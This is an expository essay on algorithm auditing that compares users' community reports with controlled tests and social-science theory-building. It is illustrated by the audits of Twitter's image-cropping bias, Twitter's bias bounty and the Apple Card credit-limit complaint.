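# From Community Reports to Controlled Tests in Algorithm Auditing

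## Community reports, controlled tests and the comparison with social-science theory

An algorithm audit is an investigation of how an algorithmic system behaves, usually by varying its inputs and examining its outputs. The system may be a search engine, a credit-scoring model or a chatbot, and the investigator may work for the company that runs it or have no connection to the company. The first papers to use the term appeared in the early 2010s. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) searched the literature and found 62 audits of systems in public use. Of these, 29 dealt with distortion, such as a search engine that favours certain news outlets, and 21 with discrimination.

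People who use algorithmic systems, or are judged by them, often notice a harm before any auditor does. Their accounts, whether in posts, complaints, interviews or workshops, are called community reports. These reports can reveal problems that a system's makers never thought to test for. But they come from people who happened to notice something and chose to speak, so they rarely show how common a harm is or what causes it. Social scientists face a similar difficulty when they study a few cases closely. Their established approach is to use the cases to build a theory, then test it on other, larger sets of data. This approach is a useful guide to what auditors can and cannot do with a community report.

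### From housing testers to automated accounts

Computing borrowed the word "audit" from social science, where an audit study is a field experiment that measures discrimination by recording how real decision-makers treat people who differ in one respect. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the method to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s. No statute yet protected civil rights, so these groups had to rely on persuasion, and they needed figures on how often discrimination occurred. Residents ran many of the surveys themselves, with training from researchers. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large in-person audits, also conducted with community groups as partners, that documented discrimination against Black tenants and homebuyers across the country.

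*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) gives as a typical example an American experiment from the early 1970s in which observers posed as couples looking for a flat. If two couples match in everything an agent could reasonably care about but differ in race, a difference in how the agent treats them points to race.

Two testers never match exactly, though. One may be friendlier, or may expect a rebuff and behave accordingly. Partly for this reason, researchers turned to correspondence studies, which replace the tester with a document. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements by fax and post, sending each employer four systematically varied résumés. A résumé has no manner that could affect the result, and a few researchers can send thousands. But a name chosen to signal race may also signal something else,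 such as class.

Some algorithm auditors run sock-puppet audits, in which programs pose as users with different characteristics and the auditor compares what the platform serves to each. Others query a system directly, pay people to test it, or collect what volunteers see on their own screens. A few read the source code. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the vast majority of audits of recommender systems infer behaviour from outputs, which limits what they can establish about how the systems work. A standard example is Latanya Sweeney's audit of Google advertising, which found that searches for names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements for arrest records. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, points out that either deliberate targeting or the past clicks of people who searched for those names could have produced this result.

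Vecchione and colleagues also note that as the method grew more rigorous, it moved away from the communities that had first asked for it and narrowed to the moments in a process that researchers can easily measure. A review of more than 100 hiring audits found only 13 that followed applicants as far as a job offer, although considerable further discrimination took place after the first callback.

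### How users audit

An audit that starts with an expert can find only what the expert thinks to look for. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The paper's alternative is everyday algorithm auditing, in which users detect, interpret and probe harmful behaviour during ordinary use. In a crowdsourced audit, by contrast, paid workers carry out tasks that a researcher has designed.

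Shen and colleagues derived a four-phase process from fifteen such episodes, four of which they studied closely. Someone comes across a problem (initiation) and tells others about it (awareness raising). Users then propose explanations and try them out (hypothesising and testing). Sometimes a company, a court or the press takes up the matter (remediation). Many audits stop early or go through the phases out of order.

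Users' hypotheses usually begin as folk theories, their own explanations of how a system works and why it treats them as it does. For example, Twitter users suspected that the site's image cropping favoured white faces. A folk theory can be wrong about the mechanism and still lead to a useful response. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes students who explained a ChatGPT lapse by saying it "forgot". A more likely cause was the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Such theories led the students to remedies such as opening a new chat, which is a reasonable response to either cause.

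Two of the four cases show that a complaint's fame has little to do with its truth. From about 2011, small-business owners came to believe that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. Other people on Yelp's forum thought the site was filtering out reviewers who looked fake because they had few friends or no profile picture. Owners filed close to 700 lawsuits but won none, because they lacked scientific evidence. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every item found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Guests confirmed this by trying other combinations of marks, and a researcher later ran a formal audit. The complaint drew little attention, though Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. The Booking.com guests had better evidence because they could set every input and see the output immediately, whereas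 no Yelp owner could observe the same business both with and without a refusal to buy advertising.

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets about four user audits. Some tweets proposed hypotheses or gathered evidence, while others spread the word, supplied context or expressed anger. Spreading the word and expressing anger seemed to matter most in getting companies and governments to respond. A researcher who picks up a complaint because it is widely discussed therefore still has to check whether it is correct.

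### Building a theory and testing one

The best-known form of theory-building is grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). A researcher derives the theory from field data by an explicit procedure. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965), later a chapter of the book, explains the procedure with a study of nurses and dying patients. The researcher assigns each incident in the notes to a category. For example, a nurse's remark that a patient "was so young" belongs to the category of "social loss", the loss that the death would represent. Before coding the next incident, the researcher compares this one with earlier incidents in the same category. After three or four codings, the researcher pauses to write down any ideas that have formed. The comparisons reveal properties of the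 category. Age mattered most in the nurses' judgments of social loss, and nurses revised those judgments as they learned more about a patient. The researchers had to refine their analysis to account for an 85-year-old woman whose "wonderful personality" outweighed her age. Coding stops when new incidents add nothing, a point known as theoretical saturation.

Glaser says the method cannot both discover a theory and provisionally test it, because the researcher gathers and codes only enough data to suggest the theory. Testing comes later and is usually quantitative. Philosophers of science who follow Hans Reichenbach make the same distinction more generally, separating the context of discovery (how someone arrives at a hypothesis) from the context of justification (the grounds for accepting it). A hypothesis may come from a dream or a grievance, and its origin is not evidence for or against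 it.

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Building Theories from Case Study Research*, turned these ideas into a sequence of steps for studying organisations. Researchers choose cases, including extreme ones, for what they can teach rather than to form a representative sample, and four to ten cases usually work well. They then treat each case as a separate experiment that can support or contradict the emerging theory, which Eisenhardt calls replication logic. In one study of company politics, a case contradicted the proposition that coalitions among executives are stable. The executive team in that case turned out to be new, and another case showed the same pattern, so the researchers revised the proposition to say that coalitions stabilise over time. Eisenhardt also warns that people jump to conclusions from a few data points and give too much weight to vivid ones, a warning that applies fully to viral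 complaints.

Eighteen years later Eisenhardt and Graebner, in *Theory Building from Cases*, described building and testing theory as two halves of one cycle. They wrote that case research suits questions of how and why but is poorly equipped for "how often" and "how many". John Creswell and Vicki Plano Clark, who wrote a standard textbook on mixed methods, combine both halves in a single project. In what they call the exploratory sequential design, a qualitative phase comes first and shapes a quantitative one. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) uses this design to study why software developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms keep using generative AI. The researchers used interviews, observation and some preliminary surveys to identify which factors mattered and improve their questions, then surveyed developers in a wider set of firms.

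Shen and colleagues built theory in Eisenhardt's sense, using four cases chosen for their differences. They compare what the users do to everyday political resistance and to the forums that marginalised groups make for themselves, not to theory-building. The parallel between a user's complaint and a theory-builder's case is an analogy, and following one complaint through can show how far it holds.

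### One complaint, step by step

According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a typical audit begins with a question, which auditors use to design scenarios that imitate particular users. Community reports come earlier, when auditors are forming the question.

Suppose a housing association uses software to score the urgency of tenants' repair requests from 0 to 100. On a tenants' forum, fourteen people complain that their requests sit for weeks, and several say the software is biased against foreigners.

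These fourteen posts are the reports and correspond to Glaser's incidents. A researcher compares them to look for a pattern. Two researchers did the equivalent in *WeAudit* (2025), coding 164 user reports about generative AI systems. In the housing case, the researcher finds that nearly all fourteen people wrote short requests in ungrammatical English. One of them was born in the town and is dyslexic. A fluent tenant with a foreign name mentions in a reply that her own repairs went smoothly. Both accounts fit poorly with the folk theory, much as the 85-year-old patient fit poorly with the rule about age, and they shift suspicion from who the tenants are to how they write.

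The researcher can now state a hypothesis that could turn out false: for the same fault, the software gives a lower score to a request in non-standard English than to one in standard English. Unlike a complainant, an auditor has to operationalise this idea by choosing a measurable quantity to stand for it. The quantity might be the score or the number of days until a plumber arrives. The non-standard English might come from the tenants' own messages or from a program that inserts errors. These choices can decide the result, and the audited company will contest them. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Amazon's face-recognition product had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots, Amazon objected that the test should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommends for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting, 80%.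 Vecchione and colleagues conclude that an audit is most meaningful when it tests a system as people really use it.

A controlled test changes one feature of the input and holds the rest fixed. The researcher writes up 200 faults, each in standard and non-standard wording, and submits both versions with the same building type and time of day. Suppose the non-standard version gets the lower score in 130 pairs, the higher score in 40 and the same score in 30. If wording made no difference, the 170 unequal pairs would split about 85 each way, and a split as lopsided as 130 to 40 would almost never occur by chance. Because nothing else differed within a pair, the researcher can attribute the gap to the wording. Current audits of language models use the same design. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) varied the stored "memories" that a chatbot keeps about its user and recorded which sources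 six models cited. A memory that identified the user as a Republican shifted the citations to the right.

The researcher then takes the result back to the tenants. They are not surprised, but they say the score is the lesser problem, because before any visit a dispatcher phones in English and closes the request if the call goes badly. The test was sound, but it measured only one stage of a longer process, just as most hiring audits stop at the callback. Grounded theory ends with writing up the theory and has no step for taking results back to the community. That step comes from the older tradition of the residents' surveys, and in this case it gives the researcher the next hypothesis to test.

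### Why the first data cannot settle the matter

If the researcher had skipped the experiment, the result would be a count showing that thirteen of the fourteen complainants wrote ungrammatical English. That count is very weak evidence, since the researcher chose grammar because it fitted those fourteen people. A complaint has dozens of features that might form a pattern. If the researcher looks at twenty unrelated ones, and each has a 5% chance of seeming significant by accident, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The most noticeable pattern is then the most likely to be written up, and checking it against the same posts can only confirm it. The posts also include almost nobody whose repairs went well, which is one form of reporting bias.

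Eisenhardt lists as a strength of case research that researchers repeatedly verify hypotheses while forming them. This is compatible with the previous point if they verify each hypothesis against cases they examine after stating it. Such cases can contradict the hypothesis, so they are real but small tests, unlike the cases that prompted it.

Fresh data are the most direct remedy, and auditors can often get them more easily than most social scientists, by sending new queries. When they cannot collect new data, they can divide the reports at random before anyone reads them, look for patterns in one part and check those patterns in the other. Eisenhardt describes a similar tactic, in which the researcher concentrates on one group of cases first and turns to the rest later. Splitting the reports guards against patterns that arise by chance but not against reporting bias, since both parts come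 from people who chose to complain.

Preregistration guards against a different temptation, which is to repeat a test until it gives the desired result. The researcher publishes a dated record of the hypothesis, measure, sample size and analysis before collecting the data. This is more important for auditors than for researchers who post résumés, because queries are quick to run. An auditor who can run 200 pairs in an afternoon can also rerun them with slightly different wording until a gap appears, and readers would never hear about the earlier attempts. Preregistration cannot improve a poor measure. If the researcher had registered the urgency score as the outcome, the telephone calls would still have gone unnoticed.

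### Where the comparison strains

An algorithmic system can change overnight, whereas nurses on a ward change their habits slowly. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, observe that online algorithms change constantly, often silently, and leave no record of what users saw. This undermines the advice to collect fresh data, because the new data may describe a different system. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat two earlier audits of how TikTok personalises its feed. In some places, obstacles prevented the researchers from running the audit at all, and they concluded that such findings reproduce poorly and hold for only a short time. When a test fails to find what users reported, the users may have been mistaken, or the company may have changed the system in between, perhaps because of the report. A company may also fix the reported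 examples but not their cause. In 2020 Google announced that it had fixed its translation service's tendency to assign stereotyped genders to professions, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages. Auditors can reduce the ambiguity by testing soon after the report, recording dates and versions, and repeating the test at intervals.

Shen and colleagues distinguish comparison-based auditing, which has to show a statistical pattern, from instance-based auditing, in which one occurrence is enough to justify a remedy. Sweeney had to compare many names because a single arrest advertisement could have appeared by chance. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people as "gorillas", nobody needed to show that this happened often, or more often than to white people, because users held that it should never happen. A low rate does not excuse an error like this, although someone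 testing a theory would want to know the rate. In such cases, tests are useful for establishing that the output was genuine, finding what else triggers it, and checking whether it comes back after the repair.

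## Twitter's image cropping: two tests of the same complaint

In September 2020, users of Twitter (now X) complained about how the site cropped their photographs. Large pictures did not fit the preview in the timeline, so software chose which part to show. Some users found that when a picture contained a white person and a Black person, the preview showed the white person. Others found that previews of women sometimes showed the chest or legs instead of the face. Two research teams, one of them inside Twitter, tested both complaints. Both teams found that the software favoured white faces, but the gaps they measured differed greatly in size. Twitter's team found that the software cropped women's photographs to the body instead of the face in at most 3 photographs out of 100, while the outside team found this in 41%.

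### The users' experiments

Colin Madland, a Canadian doctoral student, noticed the cropping while writing about the video service Zoom, which had trouble recognising Black faces when it replaced a speaker's background. He posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague. According to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020), Twitter's phone app previewed only Madland, who is white, and did so again after he reversed the picture.

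About a day later the programmer Tony Arcieri set up a test. He placed portraits of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader of the US Senate, one above the other in an image 583 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with a blank space between them. Twitter's usual 16:9 preview could show only about 330 pixels of that height, so it could never include both faces. Höppner (2020) reports in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* that the preview showed McConnell wherever Arcieri placed the two faces, and still did after he changed the colour of the ties. It showed Obama only when Arcieri inverted the colours of the whole picture.

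This controlled test ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for these two portraits. It could not show that skin colour was the explanation, because the portraits differed in other ways, such as McConnell's wide smile. Inverting the colours did not separate the possibilities, since it changes skin, clothes and background together. Höppner's newsroom, Deutsche Welle, tried two other pairs: the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, and the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise. Both times the preview showed the Black man. Other users got mixed results.

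Vinay Prabhu, who studies algorithmic bias, replaced the celebrities with faces from the Chicago Faces Database, a collection of portraits with the same lighting, pose and plain background. Gizmodo Australia reported that the preview showed the Black face in 52 of 92 trials and the white face in the other 40. Prabhu had planned a much larger test but began to reconsider it. He said in VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm* that he feared apologists would treat the 40-to-52 ratio as proof that the system was not racist.

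### How a saliency crop works

Until 2018 Twitter centred its crops on faces. It then switched to saliency, a measure of how strongly part of a picture draws the eye. Researchers measure saliency by showing people images and recording where they look, and Twitter trained a neural network on such recordings to predict it for new images. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), three Twitter researchers, describe the procedure in *Image Cropping on Twitter*:

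1. The software lays a grid of points over the image, and the model gives each point a saliency score.
2. A cropping routine takes the highest-scoring point, called the focal point, and the proportions of the preview. It repeats this for each shape of preview that different devices need.
3. If the scores on the left and right halves nearly mirror each other, the routine crops to the centre.
4. Otherwise it trims either the width or the height, keeping the focal point inside the frame.

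The cropping system doesn't check whether the focal point is on a person, so text, objects and high-contrast backgrounds can outscore a face. Because only the highest point counts, a tiny difference in scores also has a large effect. If one face scores 0.50 and another 0.49, the preview always shows the first face and never the second. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the input that yields the largest output. It helps explain why Arcieri's result was so consistent. Repeatedly posting the same two portraits provides strong evidence about how the system treats that pair, but very little about how it treats others.

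### What 92 trials can detect

Prabhu's trials used many different faces, so they provide some general information. If the software had no preference, each trial would be like a coin toss, and 92 trials would give 46 white faces on average, with a standard deviation of √92 / 2, or about 4.8. Prabhu's count of 40 is 1.25 standard deviations below 46. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the result is poor evidence that the software favoured Black faces.

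It is also poor evidence that the software was fair. Statisticians call the chance that a test detects a real effect its power, and they usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, a result counts as significant when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For that to happen in 80% of tests, the true share must lie about 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. The standard error of a share near 50% is 0.5/√n for n trials. The smallest deviation *d* that the test can reliably detect is therefore

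*d* ≈ 2.8 × 0.5/√n = 1.4/√n.

With 92 trials, a test can usually detect a deviation from an even split of about 14 to 15 percentage points or more. It would usually catch a system that chose white faces 65% of the time and usually miss one that chose them 55% of the time. Detecting a deviation of 5 points takes (1.4/0.05)², or about 780 trials.

Twitter's own tests had the same weakness. When the complaints spread, a spokesperson said that checks before the 2018 launch had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that the company used 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female. By the same formula, 200 trials can reliably detect a deviation of about 10 points. Yee and colleagues later measured an overall racial gap of 4 points, which a test with 200 trials would detect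 only about one time in five.

### Ten thousand pairs

For their larger test, Yee and colleagues collected 4,073 photographs of celebrities through Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia that records gender and ethnic group. They mapped the ethnic groups onto the racial categories of the US census and dropped any subgroup with fewer than 100 photographs. This left 621 photographs of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men.

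Four subgroups make six pairings. For each pairing, the researchers drew one photograph at random from each subgroup, joined the two side by side, and filled any difference in height with black. They recorded which photograph contained the focal point and called its subgroup "favoured". They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing, enough to detect a deviation of about 1.4 points by the formula above.

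The researchers operationalised fairness as demographic parity, the condition that a system selects members of two groups at equal rates. In a contest between two photographs, parity means that each wins half the time. Formally, the model has disparate impact on group *a* relative to group *b* if

P(R = 1 | A = *a*) / P(R = 1 | A = *b*) ≤ 1 − ε.

Here R = 1 means that the focal point falls on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is the amount of inequality that the auditor will tolerate. The model chose White women over Black men with probability 0.635. The ratio for Black men is therefore 0.365/0.635, or about 0.57, which is disparate impact even with a generous ε of 0.2. The 4-point racial gap across both genders gives 46/54, or about 0.85, which would pass with the same ε. Yee and colleagues also applied a statistical standard, under which any share above 51% shows that the model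 favours one group in their collection. Nearly any real difference meets that standard after 10,000 trials, so someone still has to judge which gaps are large enough to matter.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) supported users' complaints about race. It reports that the algorithm favored white women over Black women by 7 points and white men over Black men by 2 points. Some users had also posted examples in which the preview chose men over women, but the test found that the algorithm favored women by 8 points.

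The ±1 point that Yee and colleagues attach to each figure covers only the random drawing of pairs from their own collection. With 213 photographs of white women and 10,000 draws per pairing, each photograph was drawn about 47 times. In the worst case, where each photograph always won or always lost, having only 213 of them would create an uncertainty of six to seven points. The 13.5-point lean towards white women over Black men is large enough that it would still hold for a different set of celebrities, but the 2-point lean among men may not.

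In one variation on the experiment, scaling every photograph to the same height made no real difference. In another, the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pair, then compared the highest score from each. Black men now scored higher than white men more often than not, and the advantage of white women over Black women shrank, but women still had an advantage over men. Part of the racial gap must therefore come from how a face scores next to another picture, because joining the photographs would not have mattered if the model simply gave white faces higher scores.

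WIRED's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) reports that the researchers suggested contrast as an explanation. Many of the celebrity photographs have dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out more, and dark eyes stand out more on light skin. This fits the data, but Yee and colleagues say more experiments are needed to explain the gap. One direct test would place the same faces on light and dark backgrounds. The researchers also did not study whether the eye-tracking recordings, which reflect where particular people looked, contributed to the gap.

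### A test in the shape of the complaint

Prabhu returned to the question with two colleagues in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* (Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley, 2021). They built their test images to match the viral picture. Each was 583 by 3,000 pixels, with one face at the top, one at the bottom and a white block between them. The faces came from the Chicago Faces Database, whose volunteers had stated their own race and gender, so the researchers did not have to assign categories as Twitter's team had. They made 500 images for each of the six pairings and ran all 3,000 through the cropping systems of Twitter, Google and Apple.

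The table gives the percentage of contests won by the first-named group. The first results column uses Twitter's celebrity photographs, and the others use the tall images.

| Pairing | Celebrity photographs, Twitter's model | Tall images, Twitter's model | Tall images, Apple's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women against Black men | 64% | 90% | 22% |
| White women against Black women | 57% | 82% | 21% |
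| White men against Black men | 52% | 59% | 27% |
| White women against white men | 62% | 70% | 37% |

Twitter's model leaned the same way in both tests, but the gaps were much larger in the format users had complained about. Apple's model leaned the other way on the same images. Google's model centred between 17% and 22% of its crops on the blank space, and otherwise leaned towards Black faces or split almost evenly. Predicting where people look therefore does not inevitably produce a preference for white faces.

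These results also change how to interpret Prabhu's 92 trials. Across the four pairings of a white face with a Black one, Twitter's model chose the white face in 1,395 of 2,000 tall images, or 70%. In Prabhu's trials, which used faces from the same database, it had chosen the white face 43% of the time. A model that favoured white faces 70% of the time would almost never choose them in only 40 of 92 trials by chance, so the small sample can't fully explain the difference. The image format is a likelier reason. Birhane and colleagues found that changing the proportions, lighting or background for the same set of faces could radically shift the results. They warned that this brittleness made it easy to "ethics-wash" the figures to fit any story.

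More trials cannot solve this problem, because even 10,000 trials in an unsuitable format would precisely measure the wrong thing. One solution is to take the format from the reports, which leaves the auditor less room to influence the result by choosing the dimensions. But the figures then apply only to pictures of that kind, which users built to force a choice between people. Very few photographs on Twitter were 3,000 pixels high with a white block in the middle. In an ordinary group photograph, the people share a background and may all fit in the frame.

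An online commentary from the same team, *Critique on “Image Cropping on Twitter”*, argues that Twitter should have started from the reports too. The company had direct access to the examples its users had collected, but tested celebrity photographs from Wikidata. Even the opening illustration in Twitter's paper shows different photographs of Obama and McConnell from the ones that started the dispute. The critique also objects that Twitter would not release its list of images, so outsiders could follow the method but not repeat the exact test.

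### The complaint about women's bodies

Some users suspected that the model had learned to favor women's bodies because the people whose eye movements trained it had looked at them. They called this the "male gaze", a film theory term for the depiction of women as objects for heterosexual men to look at. This was a folk theory about the cause of something users had actually seen and reported.

Yee and colleagues took 100 photographs of men and 100 of women from their celebrity collection. They chose photographs at least 1.25 times as high as they were wide, which are more likely to show the whole body, and with more than one salient region, so that the focal point could fall somewhere other than the head. The crop missed the head in at most 3 of the 100 photographs of each gender. In those cases, the focal point was usually on something like a sports jersey number or a badge, for both men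 and women. Extra photographs of people in revealing clothes, ten for each gender, showed the same pattern. Yee and colleagues concluded that the model may not encode a male gaze, and called the analysis preliminary.

Birhane and colleagues noticed that the pictures users had posted were all tall, full-length photographs of people in front of logo-covered backdrops at events such as the Emmys and the ESPYs, an American sports award ceremony. This suggested that the logos were drawing the focal point, which fitted what Twitter's team had seen with jerseys. To test the idea on new photographs, they selected 336 full-length pictures of women on red carpets from Disney's public albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr. All were at least 1.25 times as high as wide and had logos behind the subject. They ran these through the cropping systems and labelled the results by hand.

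Twitter's system cropped to the body in 138 of the 336 images, or 41%. The rate ranged from 19% in the 2016 Emmys album to 79% in the 2016 ESPYs album. In the bad crops, the focal point was on a logo or a fashion accessory. In some of the good crops it was also on a logo, which happened to be near the face.

Both findings can be right, since the two teams drew from different populations. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because 3 failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 8.5%, far below 41%. But red-carpet photographs may be a small part of any general collection. If they made up 2% of the photographs Twitter's team could have drawn and failed 41% of the time, while the rest failed 3% of the time, a sample of 100 would contain 3.8 failures on average, too close to 3 to distinguish. Twitter's team had selected tall pictures with several salient regions, which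 raised the odds of finding a failure, but it had not selected for the one feature that all the users' examples shared.

Neither figure measures how often Twitter cropped women's heads out of their pictures. That would require a random sample of the photographs people posted, which the company had and the outside team did not. The 41% is also an imprecise estimate for red-carpet photographs. Birhane and colleagues give a margin of about five points either way, but photographs in an album share a backdrop, so they are not 336 independent trials. The failure rate was 67% across the three ESPY albums and 26% across the other four, so a different mix of events would have changed the total considerably. The study does establish that the fault was common in a recognisable kind of photograph, and that anyone posting such a picture ran a substantial risk.

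The two teams largely agree that text and logos attracted the focal point, and that the body was in the frame because the logo was near it. This counts against the folk theory, though neither team tested it completely. Birhane and colleagues used only photographs of women, so their results cannot show whether men on the same carpets were cropped any better. Neither team removed the logos from a photograph and cropped it again.

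Birhane and colleagues passed the focal points from Apple's model through Twitter's cropping rule, and all 336 crops were centred on the face. The fault therefore lay in Twitter's saliency model, not in the rule that turned its scores into a crop. They suggest it may have come from the process Twitter used to shrink the model and make it faster, or from an undisclosed outside dataset used in that process. Google's system cut off part of the face in only three pictures, but Birhane and colleagues warn against concluding that Apple's and Google's systems are better in general, because they tested only one kind of photograph and one preview shape.

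The difference in sampling also matters outside research. WIRED reported, based on 100 photographs of women, that the software "does not focus on women's bodies over women's faces". A user whose red-carpet photo had been cropped to exclude the head would have had good reason to disagree.

### What equal rates leave out

Yee and colleagues argue that no measure of parity could have settled the complaint, even one applied to the right photographs. They are concerned with representational harm, which they define as harm from a depiction that reinforces the subordination of a group, for example through stereotyping, denigration or under-representation. Unlike the harm of a refused loan, this harm depends on what a picture means to the people who see it.

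Their example is a photograph of a darker-skinned person and a lighter-skinned person, cropped to show only one of them. If the two are software engineers, hiding the darker-skinned person removes a positive image of a group that may have few. If they are criminals, showing that person could reinforce a stereotype. Under demographic parity, a crop counts the same in either case, so a system could satisfy it by hiding Black engineers and showing Black criminals in the right proportions.

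"Image Cropping on Twitter" makes a similar point about its finding on the male gaze. Viewers do not know that the software chose the crop because of a jersey number. They see a woman with her head cropped out, on a platform where many people already treat women's bodies as objects. The negative result addresses what caused the crop, but the harm that users reported can remain whatever the cause.

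Their most basic objection is to the idea that every picture has a best crop that a model can predict from eye movements. Any such system takes the decision away from the person who posted the picture, even if it chooses men and women equally often. Prabhu had reached a similar view within days of his 92 trials, when he called unbiased saliency cropping "a pipe dream".

A weakness of the argument about control is that it applies to any automatic crop, however harmless. Yee and colleagues accept that automatic cropping may suit settings with smaller audiences and less sensitive pictures. They also find a drawback in each alternative. Letting users choose the focal point gives them full control but adds work for every picture. Showing the whole image requires no model, but very long or wide pictures shrink until they are hard to read. Yee and colleagues recommend user studies, particularly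 with marginalised groups, to choose among these options.

The argument would hold even if the 10,000 pairs had shown no gaps, so it did not depend on the measurements. The measurements did correct Twitter's public claim that its tests had found no bias. They also showed that the racial lean was real and that the crops favoured women, not men as had been supposed. But they were not what persuaded Twitter to change the product.

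### Twitter's response and the bias bounty

On 1 October 2020, more than seven months before it published any results, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping. Its chief design officer, Dantley Davis, had already said the company should stop cropping pictures altogether. In March 2021 Twitter began testing showing photographs of standard proportions in full, and on 5 May it introduced the change in its phone app. The study appeared about two weeks later, along with Twitter's conclusion that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". At that point the saliency model still cropped pictures on the website and in posts with several images. Very tall or wide photographs now got a centre crop, which would have shown the blank space between the two men in Arcieri's picture.

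That summer Twitter opened the model to outsiders by adapting the bug bounty to look for social harms. Bug bounties usually pay people who find security flaws in a company's software. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had the idea for the adapted version three years earlier at the hacker conference DEF CON. Twitter (2021) accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Entrants received the cropping code and competed for five prizes worth $7,000 in total.

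The entries extended the complaint to groups that neither study had covered. According to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), they exposed potential harms to older people, disabled people and users of Arabic. According to Wagner's *Hackathon Points to More Biases in Twitter Algorithm*, the runner-up showed that the software cropped out people with white or grey hair.

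One entry, *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, shows how an outsider could reuse the company's method. Verő tested whether the software favoured the possessions of wealthy households, using pictures from Dollar Street, a project that photographs homes around the world and records each family's income. For each type of object, Verő paired photographs from the poorest quarter of homes with photographs from the richest quarter, joined them as Yee and colleagues had, and recorded which one the software favoured. Verő expected it to favour richer homes. It did for small objects such as soap and detergent, but it favoured poorer homes for floors, walls and ceilings. Verő suggests that the software was drawn to logos and full shelves, which are more common in rich homes, and to clutter, which is more common in poor ones. Verő proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the entry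 covered only 31 of more than 1,000 types of object, so the explanation is a hypothesis that needs further testing.

Verő also scored the entry under the contest's rules. Entrants earned points for each kind of harm, such as 20 for stereotyping and 15 for erasure, then multiplied the total by the sum of several multipliers, including ones for the number of users affected, the strength of the justification and the clarity of the write-up. Verő claimed 63 points for harm and multipliers adding up to 6.3, for a score of about 397. The lowest multiplier, 1.0, was for justification, because the findings were preliminary. Weak evidence therefore lowers a score relatively little if the possible harm is serious and the write-up is clear. That is reasonable for a contest meant to collect suspicions, but a high score did not mean that a harm was common or even confirmed.

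In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021), Kyra Yee, the lead author of Twitter's study, hoped for a formal way for the community to submit concerns that the team had not thought of. The bounty contest only partly provided this. It lasted one week and covered a model that the company was already retiring. It also required entrants to run the code, whereas Madland had needed only a photograph and an account to raise his complaint.

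Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, raises a different objection in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. He argues that the scheme mostly revealed how powerless regulators were. Twitter had chosen which system to open and when, and nothing obliged other companies to do the same. Some did so voluntarily. Humane Intelligence, an organisation that promotes the testing of AI systems, later announced a series of ten bias bounties with support from Google's charitable arm. The first asked entrants to build a model that predicts whether a given prompt will lead a chatbot into factual error or bias, so it rewarded tools for finding faults instead of reports of faults.

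## The Apple Card: a complaint the data did not bear out

Anyone with Twitter's cropping code could run it on new pictures, but credit limits are harder to check from outside because the evidence is in applicants' private files. In November 2019, customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower limits than men. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks chartered in the state and had access to those files, investigated. It analysed nearly 400,000 applications and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

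### Twenty times his wife's limit

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the card that August. Apple branded it, while Goldman decided whom to approve and how much each customer could borrow. Cardholders could not add a second user to an account, so spouses who both wanted the card had to apply separately and could compare the results.

On 7 November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began tweeting that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where what either spouse earns during the marriage generally belongs to both. His post, quoted by Silicon Republic, blamed a "black-box algorithm". Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, replied that he had received ten times his wife's limit, though they had no separate accounts or assets. By that Saturday the Department had opened an investigation.

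In *About the Apple Card*, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote that she had held credit in the United States far longer than her husband, had never paid late and had a higher credit score. Apple Card staff told her "It's just the algorithm", and a manager later said her limit would rise to match her husband's, without really explaining why. Goldman raised the limits of both women within days.

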